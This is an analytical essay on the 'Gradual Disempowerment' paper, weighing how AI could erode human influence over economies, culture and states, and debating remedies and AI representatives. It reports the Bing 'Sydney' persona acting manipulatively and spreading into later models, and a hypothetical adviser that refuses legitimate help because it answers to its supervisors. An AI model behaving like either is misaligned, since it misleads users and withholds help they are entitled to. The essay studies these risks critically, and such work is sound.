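Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They see culture as evolving, since people copy some ideas more than others and the ones they copy survive. Some ideas, such as recipes, money or ways of settling a dispute, spread because they are useful, while others spread because they exploit human weaknesses.

Until now, every idea has needed people to hold it, which has limited how harmful an idea could become. An idea that ruins its believers tends to die out, either because too few believers remain or because their community loses out to communities with better ideas. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, by his account, rejected violence and sex. A crusade and the Inquisition probably did more to end the sect than celibacy did, but defeat by a rival group is also a kind of selection.

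The limit on harmful beliefs is loose, since people have believed many terrible things without dying out. It was also getting looser before AI. Duvenaud credits the economist Robin Hanson with observing that rich societies can hold bad ideas for a long time without suffering much, and that a single global culture has no rivals that could replace it. If this is right, AI would remove what is left of a safeguard that prosperity had already weakened.

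AI could replace people in creating, selecting and spreading ideas. It already produces songs, pictures and essays, and recommendation systems choose what a person sees next. People also pick up facts, phrases and opinions in conversation with AI systems. Duvenaud pointed out that people who once fought over the wording of Wikipedia now care how ChatGPT describes a controversial subject. If AI systems also learn from one another's output, an idea could spread because machines can easily process and reproduce it, whether or not it benefits anyone. In the worst case, Kulveit and colleagues argue, an ideology hostile to people would no longer need many people to sustain it.

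AI could also speed up cultural change. Companies already show different people different versions of an advertisement and keep the one that gets the most clicks. AI systems could test far more versions of far more things, including conspiracy theories and political slogans. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and the authors doubt that societies would have years to get used to each new invention.

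People would have good reasons to rely on AI systems. Most people want more patience and affection than they get from others, and AI systems can supply both at any hour. They can also offer tutoring and something like therapy to people who could not otherwise afford it. And once enough of a person's friends discuss the news through an AI system, going without becomes awkward, much like going to court without a lawyer.

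Kulveit and colleagues' main example is "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were then enough to bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an early case of a cultural pattern that survives because machines can easily represent and reproduce it.

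The Sydney story is vivid but fairly weak evidence. Sydney spread at first because people found it funny or alarming, which is how gossip spreads. Language models can also imitate Sherlock Holmes, so their ability to imitate Sydney doesn't show that it has escaped human control. The companies disliked Sydney and usually adjusted their products to keep it from appearing, so people were still deciding what survived. It does show that a pattern can get from one company's model into another's without anyone intending it.

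Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours a newer example. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but gave up because so many users had become attached to it. He considered this a good example of an unplanned cultural force directing computing resources to a particular AI. But he agreed that it was not disempowerment in itself, since people wanted GPT-4o and got it.

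Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-assisted coups, raised a related objection to the paper. He argued that as long as people have most of the money, whoever produces culture will have to produce what people like, even if all the producers are machines. Duvenaud accepted that some AI systems might always earn money by catering to human tastes, but he expected this market to become very small compared with the culture that machines made for one another. So the argument about culture depends heavily on the argument about the economy, at least at first, because people who lost their purchasing power would also lose much of their say over culture.

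The fourth premise, that AI would intensify incentives that are already bad, is easier to defend here. Duvenaud mentioned clickbait, which many viewers regret spending time on. Many producers would prefer to make something better, but those who do lose the audience. Giving every producer an obedient AI assistant would probably just result in more effective clickbait, because the audience would still click on the same things.

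Culture poses a difficulty that the economy does not, because the authors define alignment by what people want, and culture helps determine what people want. In a footnote, they observe that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to most people in history. A culture that gradually taught people to enjoy having no influence would count as well aligned by the authors' definition, so someone who thinks that outcome is bad needs another standard.

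### States

States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that lives off taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and free enough to be productive, whether or not it cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, attribute universal schooling and wider political rights partly to this dependence. They add that even an autocracy may invest so much in its people that they eventually demand a say in government, as happened in South Korea and Taiwan.

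Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and they have relatives among the people they might have to shoot at. This gives a government reason for restraint, because its forces may turn against it or stand aside while somebody else does. Human forces also make coups harder. Duvenaud described someone who goes on the radio and claims to be the new president. At present, people can call a few soldiers to check whether the claim is true. With an automated army, whoever has the administrator's password holds power, and outsiders may be unable to tell who that is.

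Officials interpret laws, use their discretion and sometimes delay or question a bad instruction. Most citizens also obey the law and pay their taxes without anyone forcing them, and few governments would have the means to force everybody. This dependence on officials and citizens helps give elections their effect, because a president who loses and refuses to leave still needs thousands of people to turn up for work.

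AI could loosen all of these ties. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated forces would not desert, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it started. AI systems could draft and apply laws too long and complicated for citizens to follow. Governments would have strong reasons to allow this. They would fear falling behind rival states, they would save money, and many would welcome AI officials that took no bribes and had no political ambitions.

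Duvenaud's examples of states' dependence on people come from Canada. He believes that its governments ended their Covid lockdowns earlier than public health officials wanted because the economy needed people at work. In the summer of 2025, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods because of the risk of fire but let industry carry on there. Lorry drivers protested against a vaccine rule by parking their lorries in Ottawa and honking for weeks. Duvenaud remarked that in future nobody would have a big truck. These are anecdotes, and some have other explanations. Vaccines and voters' impatience, for example, also helped to end the lockdowns. The New Brunswick case is the clearest, because under the same fire risk the government allowed only the activity it needed.

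### Rentier states

Rentier states already depend less on their citizens than other states do, because they get most of their income from external rents, such as oil revenue, instead of from taxing their people. If the paper's political argument is correct, such states should treat their citizens worse, or at least listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues consider rentier states the best existing illustration of what AI could do. In their account, citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

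Duvenaud contrasted two oil-rich countries, Saudi Arabia and Norway. In Saudi Arabia, relatives of the ruling family and other favoured people have comfortable positions but little political freedom, and anyone who makes trouble for Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman risks losing at least that position. Norway's democratic government has committed to sharing the proceeds from its oil.

The comparison does not show that oil made the difference, because Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy before it found oil, and Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades. A windfall may mostly reinforce whatever institutions a country already has. That would be good news for today's democracies, which would meet AI with democratic institutions already in place, as Norway met oil. But Norway never stopped needing its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay substantial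 taxes, so Norway is a poor test of what a democracy does when it can manage without them.

Saudi Arabia is also an incomplete test, because it needs less tax from its citizens but still relies on human soldiers, police and civil servants, and on many foreign workers. AI might remove this dependence too, so its effect could be stronger than oil's has been. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an example and do not test the theory statistically. Comparing two countries with such different histories makes the political argument plausible but does not show how large the effect would be.

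### Where democracy came from

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination proved to be the best way to achieve growth. States that adopted them became richer and stronger than those that didn't. In Wiblin's summary, liberal democracy is an "aberration" that appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution, when it became profitable to have educated and fairly free workers. If competition favoured democracy only because people were useful, it could favour another system when people are no longer useful.

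He supported this with a story from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the 1700s, armies of ordinary men with muskets became more effective than knights backed by badly armed peasants. These armies needed soldiers with some education, so Prussia began to educate its people, although its elites disliked the idea. Duvenaud suggested that if competition could force rulers to invest in their people, it could also force them to stop.

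But the story is about education, and Prussia was an absolute monarchy that stayed far from democratic for more than a century afterwards. It shows that a state may invest in people because it needs them, which is implicit alignment, but not that the investment leads to votes. In the same interview, Duvenaud also gave a different explanation for political liberalism. He said Europe's wars of religion were so destructive that people eventually saw the advantage of agreeing to disagree. People could presumably remember that lesson even after losing their jobs.

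Political scientists have found good evidence that competition affects what states are like. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that sovereign territorial states had advantages over rival forms of organisation. Standardising weights and measures, for example, made their economies more efficient, which increased their capacity to wage war. But he was writing about territorial states in general, which can be democracies or dictatorships.

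*Anarchy as architect*, a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues that Kulveit and colleagues cite, offers the closest support for Duvenaud. It argues that competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, and that a technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to less equal kinds of state. This is nearly the same as Duvenaud's argument, but it is about technology in general.

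Other work gives competition a smaller role. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, used game theory to model when smaller political units accept an imperial centre's terms. They questioned the familiar view that war drives states to extract more from their populations, arguing that leaders try to maximise their resources whether or not they face a foreign threat. In their account, better transport and communications did more to centralise power, by making direct rule cheaper, and foreign competition sped this up only where rulers already had reason to want it. If they are right, AI could centralise power further by making direct rule cheaper still, and a truce between the great powers might not be enough to protect citizens from their own governments.

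Competition may also affect states differently. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), a conference paper, democracies with strong allies after 1945 responded to military threats by lowering taxes at first and moving public money towards social spending, and they were able to raise taxes in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies immediately took as much as they could and failed to build lasting tax systems. If governments respond so differently to similar pressure, competition alone cannot explain how they treat people. Duvenaud also reported that someone had answered MacInnes and colleagues with a mathematical model in which two rival powers settle into a stable pattern of high welfare spending, and he was delighted that somebody had made the argument precise enough to disagree with.

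Overall, the evidence that rivalry shapes how states tax, fight and administer is much stronger than the evidence that it produced democracy. Even if people won the vote partly because they were useful, they would not necessarily lose it when they stopped being useful, because institutions often outlast the conditions that created them. When Wiblin doubted that Britain would cancel its elections as soon as AI had taken everyone's job, Duvenaud agreed that the change would be slower. He expected support for democracy, and people's ability to object, to decline over time.

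Duvenaud also expected democracy to become a burden. If most people lived on a state income, they could improve their position only by demanding a larger one, and they would have all day to do so. A government might then restrict protest just to keep functioning. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing political power partly because they had so much time and ability to use it. Duvenaud accepted this description, and thought governments would crack down on citizens who could cause a lot of disruption and whose work they no longer needed.

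### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The invented economy above can illustrate both relative disempowerment, which leaves people comfortable, and absolute disempowerment, which does not. Output has risen from 100 to 400, and wages have fallen from 60 to 20. Suppose the government taxes the owners of AI and pays 40 to households. Households have 60 again and can buy what they bought before, but this is now 15% of output instead of 60%, and two-thirds of it depends on a political decision. They are relatively disempowered. Businesses have less reason to make what households want, and most of the economy may be building data centres for purposes that few people understand.

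Now suppose that households spend half of their 60 on food, housing and energy. AI companies need land and power too, and bid up prices until the same necessities cost 90. Households still have 60, so they can no longer feed and house themselves, even though the economy is four times as large as before. This is absolute disempowerment. Some other things might be very cheap at the same time. The authors mention virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind.

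*Gradual Disempowerment* uses many Indigenous peoples of North America as a real-world example of relative cultural disempowerment. They have better means than ever of making traditional art, recording their knowledge and keeping in touch with one another, but they have little influence over the countries they live in. The paper suggests that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position. The comparison slightly understates the harm, because these peoples also lost most of their land and a great many lives in losing their influence.

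A relatively disempowered population would still vote and might be well governed, but its politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat its citizens as a nuisance or a threat and could take away their freedoms without fearing a strike, a mutiny or a revolution.

Duvenaud thinks the comfortable stage could last for a long time, because goods and services would be cheap and nobody would gain much by making people's lives worse. He expects the trouble to begin when the machine economy has doubled often enough for something basic, perhaps land or power, to become scarce again. He imagines a family living happily on an acre of land while others complain that its land and sunlight could support millions of digital minds. He doesn't find this especially exotic, and he compares it to the way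 people already defend property taxes on the grounds that they lead old couples to leave houses that are too big for them.

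## Whether one system could correct another

People have often used one social system to repair another. When British cotton mills employed small children, campaigners publicised the conditions and Parliament eventually restricted the practice. Newspapers and protesters have also restrained governments. So even if AI weakened people's influence over the economy, they could hope to restrain companies through the state, and the state through public opinion.

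Kulveit and colleagues think this hope is too weak to rely on. They add two premises to the four they started from:

5. Economies, cultures and states depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them become steadily more misaligned, especially at the same time, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs. This would be an existential catastrophe.

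### Why the systems might fail together

Influence between systems can work against people as easily as for them. A state can tax and regulate companies, but companies that profit from AI can also spend part of that profit lobbying the state for rules that let them profit more. Companies already lobby for favorable rules, but for now they have to compete with unions and with voters whose work and taxes the government needs.

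Governments can reshape culture too. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects politicians to fight over system prompts, the instructions an AI system receives before a user types anything. A politician who now offers a group a subsidy could instead promise to add a line telling AI systems to put that group first.

Culture might in turn weaken people's control over the state. Duvenaud imagines people with little left to lose campaigning for the rights of their AI companions, while anyone who wants to keep human privileges seems old-fashioned. He accepts that the campaigners may be right. But as long as people have votes that matter, he expects strong selection for AI systems that can change voters' minds or get themselves counted as voters.

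This influence does sometimes favour people who have little power. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, after mass petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar, though many historians think the trade was still profitable. Cultural pressure on the state overcame a strong economic interest. However, the campaigners were consumers and taxpayers, and some were voters, so they could use their own influence on behalf of people who had less. After gradual disempowerment, hardly any people would have such influence to use.

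The competitive pressure that pushes companies towards AI also acts on governments and on the people who produce culture. A finance minister who depends on AI companies' profits for revenue, or a defence minister who needs their technology to counter a neighbour's drones, is not well placed to slow those companies down.

Suppose each of the three systems has a one in five chance of failing people. If the chances are independent, all three fail together only once in 125 times, so people can nearly always use a working system to correct a failing one. If a single pressure determines whether all three fail, they fail together once in five times. These odds are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but three systems with the same weakness may protect people little better than one.

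Even if one system can correct another, people then depend more on the system making the correction. If the state makes up for what people lose in the economy, for example, it becomes more important to them that the state stays aligned. Jan Kulveit has compared such proposals to a shell game, because the hard part always turns out to be somewhere else. People may respond to the worry that automation could end human economic power by saying that the state will redistribute the money, and to doubts about the state by saying that democratic culture will keep it honest.

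### A basic income, step by step

Universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, is a familiar proposal for replacing lost wages. In the invented economy from the previous section, output rises from 100 to 400, wages fall from 60 to 20, and the state pays households 40 to make up the difference. Suppose the state raises the money by taxing all wages and profits at 30%.

| | Before | After |
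|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 30 | 120 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Basic income | 0 | 40 |
| Share of household income (before tax) that comes from the state | 0% | 67% |

The state can easily afford this. The basic income takes a third of its revenue and leaves 80 for everything else, up from 30.

But households now depend on the state for two-thirds of their income, while the state depends much less on them than it did. A general strike used to threaten at least 60% of the state's revenue, and probably far more because profits would have stopped too, but now it threatens 5%. The government's revenue comes almost entirely from the owners of AI, who would like to pay less and can threaten to move. Citizens can still vote, but the government has lost its financial reason for looking after them.

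Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens would then become something like full-time activists, campaigning for the government to give their own group a larger payment. He compared them to baby birds cheeping for food, each fed at the others' expense. The total might grow quickly, but nobody living on the payment could make it grow faster, so people would still compete over shares.

He thinks this would also make people less tolerant. People lose little by letting their neighbours live as they please when those neighbours earn their own living. If everyone lives on the same government budget, the government has to decide who deserves what, and each group has a reason to argue that another group's way of life deserves less.

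The government would also have to decide who qualifies for a basic income. Rob Wiblin pointed out that, with no limit, people who wanted very large families could have them at everyone else's expense, so a basic income might have to come with restrictions on having children. Duvenaud agreed and added that any rule the government chose would influence who multiplied, much as natural selection does, and that a bad one could push everyone to have as many children as possible to keep their share.

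He admitted that the baby-bird picture might not be a "slam-dunk argument", because people could also campaign together for a larger total, which would benefit everyone. He was anxious not to persuade anyone that they were already in a zero-sum contest, and said it would be a tragedy if doing so damaged liberalism today. He thinks a good outcome would probably include redistribution, with carefully designed guarantees that people receive a share of what machines produce, but that these guarantees are more fragile than they look.

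### Pensioners, Alaskans and Emiratis

No country has tried a basic income after most of its citizens became unemployable. But rich democracies already support millions of people who do no paid work, especially pensioners, and generally treat them well. Older people vote in large numbers, and governments are careful not to upset them. The treatment of pensioners is a reasonable objection to the idea that states look after only the people they need.

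Pensioners have advantages that an entirely unemployed population would lack. Most paid taxes for decades and feel they earned their pensions. Their children still work and expect the same treatment later, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger the workers it still needs.

Alaska has come closer to a basic income. Since 1982 it has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from the earnings of a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend competes with schools and roads for money in each budget. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature mostly refused to fund it.

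The Alaskan case supports Duvenaud on two points. The payment was easier to cut than many people had assumed, and arguments about its size came to dominate the state's politics. But most Alaskans had jobs and did not depend on the money, and they lost no other rights when the state cut it. They replaced the governor, which is roughly what a democracy should allow. The case is evidence that a state payment is insecure, but it gives little reason to think that its recipients lose control of the government.

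The United Arab Emirates may be a better model. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, discussed it on the podcast of the research organisation Forethought as a preview of government after scarcity. Emirati citizens are about a tenth of the population. The state gives them generous benefits and very little political power, and foreigners do most of the work. This looks much like relative disempowerment, and it has been comfortable for the citizens for decades.

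The Emirates, however, do not fit the paper's theory well, because the state needs foreign workers' labour more than its citizens' labour, yet treats its citizens much better. Citizenship evidently matters more there than usefulness. Foreign workers are also easy to replace and send home, so each has little bargaining power even though the country could not do without them as a group. This is mildly encouraging for people facing AI, since a state may keep looking after its citizens out of loyalty or habit. But human rulers chose whom to favour, and AI might change who makes that choice.

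Owning assets might be safer than relying on an allowance, because a family that owned shares would not have to ask the government for money every year. *Why UBI won't save us from AI* transcribes an October 2025 panel, hosted by Asterisk Magazine, GiveDirectly and SwissNex, on the practical limits of basic income and an alternative called "predistribution". This generally means spreading income-producing assets, such as shares in AI companies, before the profits arrive, instead of taxing the profits afterwards.

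But property rights also depend on the state to enforce them, and owners can miss out on new wealth. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed the new fortunes. He also said that an ordinary person who expected AI to succeed could not buy shares directly in most of the large AI companies at the time, because those companies were private. Nobody had designed this to keep people out. The aristocracy is a fairly comforting precedent, because it declined slowly and hardly any of its members starved.

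### From lost influence to extinction

A temporary loss of influence would be bad but not existential, so much of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues depends on their claim that the loss would be "effectively irreversible". Because they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself, they need to show that the loss would be permanent, but not that it would lead to extinction.

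*Gradual Disempowerment* argues fairly well that a loss of human influence would be hard to reverse, because people would have lost the means by which they might recover it, such as strikes and mutinies. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how these losses could reinforce one another and limit both resistance and repair. A population that loses its income, for example, may also lose the newspapers and lawyers it would have used to win the income back.

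Duvenaud and his co-authors also argue that the loss of human control would be global. If one country kept people in charge and prospered, others could copy it, but if it fell behind, competition would push it to stop keeping people in charge. The argument depends on countries failing to agree on common limits. They often do, though they have agreed to restrict chemical weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

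"Gradual Disempowerment" says that the loss of human influence would be permanent but gives little argument for this. People without influence may be unable to recover it by their own efforts, but they might still regain it through a war between machine-run states, an economic collapse, or a decision by AI systems to return it. Duvenaud himself told 80,000 Hours that past empires had always failed to make their values last. He would probably answer that upheaval among machines needn't benefit people, since the fall of one competitor usually makes room for another. That is plausible, but recovery would still be possible, even if unlikely.

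The step from disempowerment to extinction depends on whether people without influence could keep the resources they need to live. Farming already takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. As an economy grows, feeding everyone takes a smaller share of its output, which makes generosity easier. But the amount of land does not grow, and as machines' possible uses for it become more valuable, using it to feed people means giving up more. "Gradual Disempowerment" does not work out which effect would be larger.

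Wiblin thought people would probably have made some agreement by then to keep part of the Earth. Machines could expand into the rest of the solar system, so they would give up almost nothing by leaving people a large part of one planet. Duvenaud asked whom people would make this agreement with. He compared people to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the jungle, but if the city grows one house at a time, somebody will eventually live next door and want that land.

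He also conceded that he could not decisively explain why people would fail to keep some small income forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. *Gradual Disempowerment* says only that extinction is plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writing that people are unlikely to survive such a loss of control for long. The risk is serious enough to study, but the evidence for lost influence is considerably stronger than the evidence for extinction.

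### Limits, taxes and better institutions

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics that might show people's influence declining, as well as several kinds of remedy. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict how independently AI systems act in some fields, and limit their right to own assets or trade. They could also tax AI revenue progressively and spend the money on households and subsidies for human workers. Social norms could discourage AI that acts without anyone being accountable for it.

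"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that such limits would probably be stopgaps. Most of them mean giving up something valuable, such as cheaper medicine or faster courts, and the more people give up, the more they gain by getting round the limit. A company can move to a country with looser rules, which then gains revenue and a reason to keep them loose. Limits would therefore need wide international support to last.

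Companies can also obey a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the law requires a human loan officer to approve every loan, and a bank's AI system recommends a thousand loans a day. In an eight-hour day the officer has under half a minute for each one, and the bank has a strong incentive to hire officers who sign quickly. The bank complies with the law, but no person there is really deciding which loans to make.

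Duvenaud expects voters to face the same problem. He told 80,000 Hours that every politician would promise to protect human jobs but none would have a workable way to slow automation, so voters would elect one "pro-human" candidate after another and be disappointed each time. He added that a government does not let people vote on matters it considers important enough, and that nobody had ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. This is nearly right, although Swiss voters did reject a ban on nuclear weapons in 1962.

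A stopgap may still be worth having if it gives people time to improve their institutions before they lose influence over them. Taxes have an advantage over bans because they raise money even if companies keep using AI. But if the government simply pays that money out as a basic income, people again depend on a state that does not depend on them.

Other remedies would strengthen people instead of holding back machines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and rules that keep AI-written laws and scientific work understandable to people. They also suggest AI representatives that would each speak for one person and could keep up with machine competition.

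Forecasting could also help. Duvenaud wants forecasts of the effects of particular policies. He thinks companies have little reason to provide these, though they already have plenty of reason to predict prices. A politician could more easily defend a costly agreement if a model that all sides trusted predicted disaster without it. But whoever trained that model would have a lot of influence.

Wiblin raised the more ambitious idea that rival powers could build an AI system that each could inspect and trust to enforce an agreement between them. Duvenaud favoured developing such tools sooner, but warned that machines would find them easier to use than people would. Attempts to build organisations that run themselves could produce some that nobody can shut down.

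None of these measures amounts to a concrete plan, and "Gradual Disempowerment" admits that nobody has one, so it calls for research on aligning whole systems of people, institutions and machines. Such research would have to start by working out how very capable AI could run much of a society while people kept real influence over it, since nobody has a convincing picture of this.

Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that all the options he knows of seem horrible, especially to anyone who rejects collective steering on principle. Duvenaud suspects that the only lasting good outcomes involve strong global coordination, but that also frightens him, because a mistake at that level could last just as long.

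## Whether aligned AI representatives would be enough

AI representatives have caused more argument than any other remedy in the gradual disempowerment paper. An AI representative is an AI system that is aligned with one person and advises, negotiates and acts for them. A tenant's representative could bargain over the rent with the landlord's representative, and warn the tenant about a bill in parliament that would make eviction easier. Some technical alignment researchers think people with such help would hardly need the other remedies. If they are right, the best response to gradual disempowerment is the alignment research that Duvenaud considered less neglected.

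### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the most detailed case for this view. He did so in a long exchange on the forum LessWrong, under the post in which Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper. He asked what would happen if researchers solved "single-single alignment", which means getting one AI system to do what one person wants. His reasoning was roughly this:

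1. If researchers solve single-single alignment, people can have AI advisers that are wise, honest and on their side.
2. Before people change how a company or government works, they will ask these advisers what would follow, and the advisers will warn them if the change would leave them powerless.
3. People who have power want to keep it, so they will act on the warning.
4. They will be able to act, because shareholders, board members and voters will still control their organisations and can vote for something else.
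5. If a few organisations go wrong anyway, everybody else can restrain them through the courts.

He concluded that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential risk once researchers had solved alignment.

The argument assumes only that leaders act in their own interest. A chief executive just has to ask whether a new management system will make her irrelevant, and refuse it if so. Greenblatt thought few leaders would hand their organisation to an AI that served the organisation's mission instead of them, because doing so would be plainly against their interests.

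He allowed that problems people can solve only by coordinating might be an exception. But he did not expect even those to be existential, because of alignment researchers' strategy-stealing assumption. This assumption holds that an AI working for people can copy whatever an equally capable AI with no human master can do to gain influence, so people should keep roughly the share of influence they started with. He admitted that his argument was not airtight. In principle, everyone's pursuit of power could leave everyone with almost nothing, but he did not find this very plausible and did not think the paper had shown it.

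Another commenter reached a similar conclusion from *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that accepts correction from its user. This commenter understood a corrigible AI to be an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than servants who carry someone in a chair. People with such AIs would not fall behind the machines, the commenter argued, because the machines would be part of them. The commenter added that corrigibility was still a concept, far from a technical plan.

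### When good advice is not enough

Duvenaud answered Greenblatt in the comments on Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He wrote that even perfectly aligned representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. These are problems in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He was not certain, and said the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

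His example was an arms race. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, must each choose between keeping human officers in command of its army and handing command to a faster AI. The scores below are invented and measure how well each state's citizens do, counting both their safety and their influence over the army. A's score comes first.

| | B keeps officers | B hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
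| **A keeps officers** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A hands over to AI** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

A's government asks its representative what to do. If B keeps its officers, A gets 10 by handing over and 8 by keeping its own. If B hands over, A gets 4 by handing over too and 1 by keeping its officers. So the honest advice is to hand over, and B's representative gives the same advice for the same reasons. Each state ends up with 4, when each would have had 8 if both had kept their officers.

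The representatives may well warn both governments that this will happen. But neither government can act on the warning unless the other does too, because a government that acts alone gets 1. Greenblatt's third premise fails here even though the leaders are selfish, well informed and perfectly advised.

An enforceable agreement would change the result. Suppose both states promise to keep their officers, and a state that breaks the promise loses 4 points, perhaps by forfeiting money it deposited with a third party.

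| | B keeps officers | B hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps officers** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| **A hands over to AI** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now each state does better by keeping the officers, whatever the other does, and both get 8. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only four violations in ten, a state that cheats loses 1.6 points on average. It then averages 8.4 when the other state keeps its promise, which is more than the 8 it would get by keeping its own.

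AI might help by watching for violations more closely than human inspectors can, or by enforcing the agreement if both sides could examine how the AI worked. Greenblatt's optimism seems most reasonable if such tools exist.

Cleverer negotiators could also make agreement harder. Duvenaud worried about "precommitment races", in which each side hurries to commit to a demand before the other does. Suppose the two states could also sign a treaty that favours A, worth 9 to A and 5 to B. If A's representative irrevocably commits to refusing anything else, B's best reply is to accept, since 5 is better than the 4 it would get without a treaty. B's representative can foresee this and will try to commit first to a treaty that favours B. If both commit at the same moment, there is no treaty and each state gets 4. Duvenaud also suggested that a weaker party might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal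 because it feared it would eventually lose its power under the deal anyway.

Governments have had good advice on climate change, a large collective action problem, since at least 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment. Global emissions have since risen by more than half. Most governments accept the panel's findings, but each would pay the full cost of its own cuts and share the benefit with every other country. More intelligent advice would not change that by itself, though better ways to check and enforce promises might.

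### Two teams and a month's delay

Another commenter in the LessWrong exchange gave Greenblatt a simpler model. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in the first team tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and those in the second tell theirs to do the same but keep them in charge. The commenter predicted that the first team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

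Greenblatt argued that staying in charge would put the second team at little disadvantage. Its AI could pursue power in the same way as the rival team's AI, let the team's people decide how to use that power in the long run, and use a tiny fraction of its resources to keep them alive. If the teams were otherwise equal, the second would win almost half the time.

He also worked out a case in which researchers have not solved alignment. Depending on luck, the second team is anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. The team then stops for a month to do safety work that has a 50% chance of success. It is still ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, and its AI is aligned in half of those cases. Its people therefore win one time in six, instead of one time in two. Greenblatt agreed that this was bad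 but blamed the alignment failure, not gradual disempowerment.

Greenblatt thought he and the other commenter differed mainly over whether the month's delay was a one-off. He expected that people who accepted the delay once would get AIs that could align their own successors. The other commenter expected the choice between safety and performance to recur, because even a perfectly aligned AI would take a lot of resources to verify. In that case, a careful team would have to stop repeatedly, while a team that trusted its AI without checking would pull ahead.

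### Whom the AIs would serve

Kulveit questioned the assumption that AIs would serve individuals. Companies, governments and other organisations develop and deploy most AI, and he expects them to align it with their own interests. He asked Greenblatt whether current AIs were aligned with individual people, and gave his own impression that they were not and that nobody was seriously trying to make them so. For example, an insurance company's claims system may be polite and truthful to the claimant, but it serves the insurer's interests.

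Kulveit also doubted that powerful people control their organisations as fully as Greenblatt supposed. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institution they nominally lead, and receive power, status and money in return. A party leader who privately thinks a policy is foolish may defend it for years because the party needs it. Such a leader might see little difference between keeping personal power and keeping the institution strong, and so might approve a change that helps the institution but makes future leaders unnecessary.

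Duvenaud imagined an honest AI adviser telling a user that the country was indeed on course for gradual disempowerment, and that avoiding it would take massive government reform. The adviser would then say it could not help with anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned systems were supervising it, and would offer some mental health advice instead. This is a joke, but it illustrates a gap in the second premise. An honest adviser can still have limits on what it may help with, and the people who set those limits may benefit from the way things are.

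Greenblatt had expected objections of this kind. In the comment Kulveit was answering, he wrote that at least some people would keep their power even if many others were deluded. He could not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before their own organisations deceived them. He was more worried that a few of them would secretly align an institution's AIs with themselves and deny everyone else access to good advisers.

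The same disagreement came up under Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where Kulveit asked whom a government's AIs would obey. He argued that if they are aligned with the state as a whole, human officials will end up approving whatever the AIs propose, and if they are aligned with the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the first outcome and adjust the AIs' goals.

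A third possibility is modelled on civil servants, who follow elected ministers' instructions only if the instructions are lawful. Courts decide what is lawful. Developers could try to build AIs that work under the same rules. People would then keep as much control as the law gave them, provided that someone other than the AIs could still interpret and change the law.

### Monkeys with activists

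Duvenaud compares a person with an AI representative to a monkey with an animal rights activist. He used the analogy in October 2024, before the paper appeared, when Filan suggested that people would own the AIs and could tell them to prevent anything bad. Duvenaud agreed that this would be good to have, but asked Filan to think of monkeys whose human advocates care only about the monkeys' interests. The activists win some parks and legal protections, but they tend not to be powerful, and their influence doesn't grow the way a company's or a state's does. If land became scarce, they would have to tell parents not to build homes for their children because the park belonged to the monkeys.

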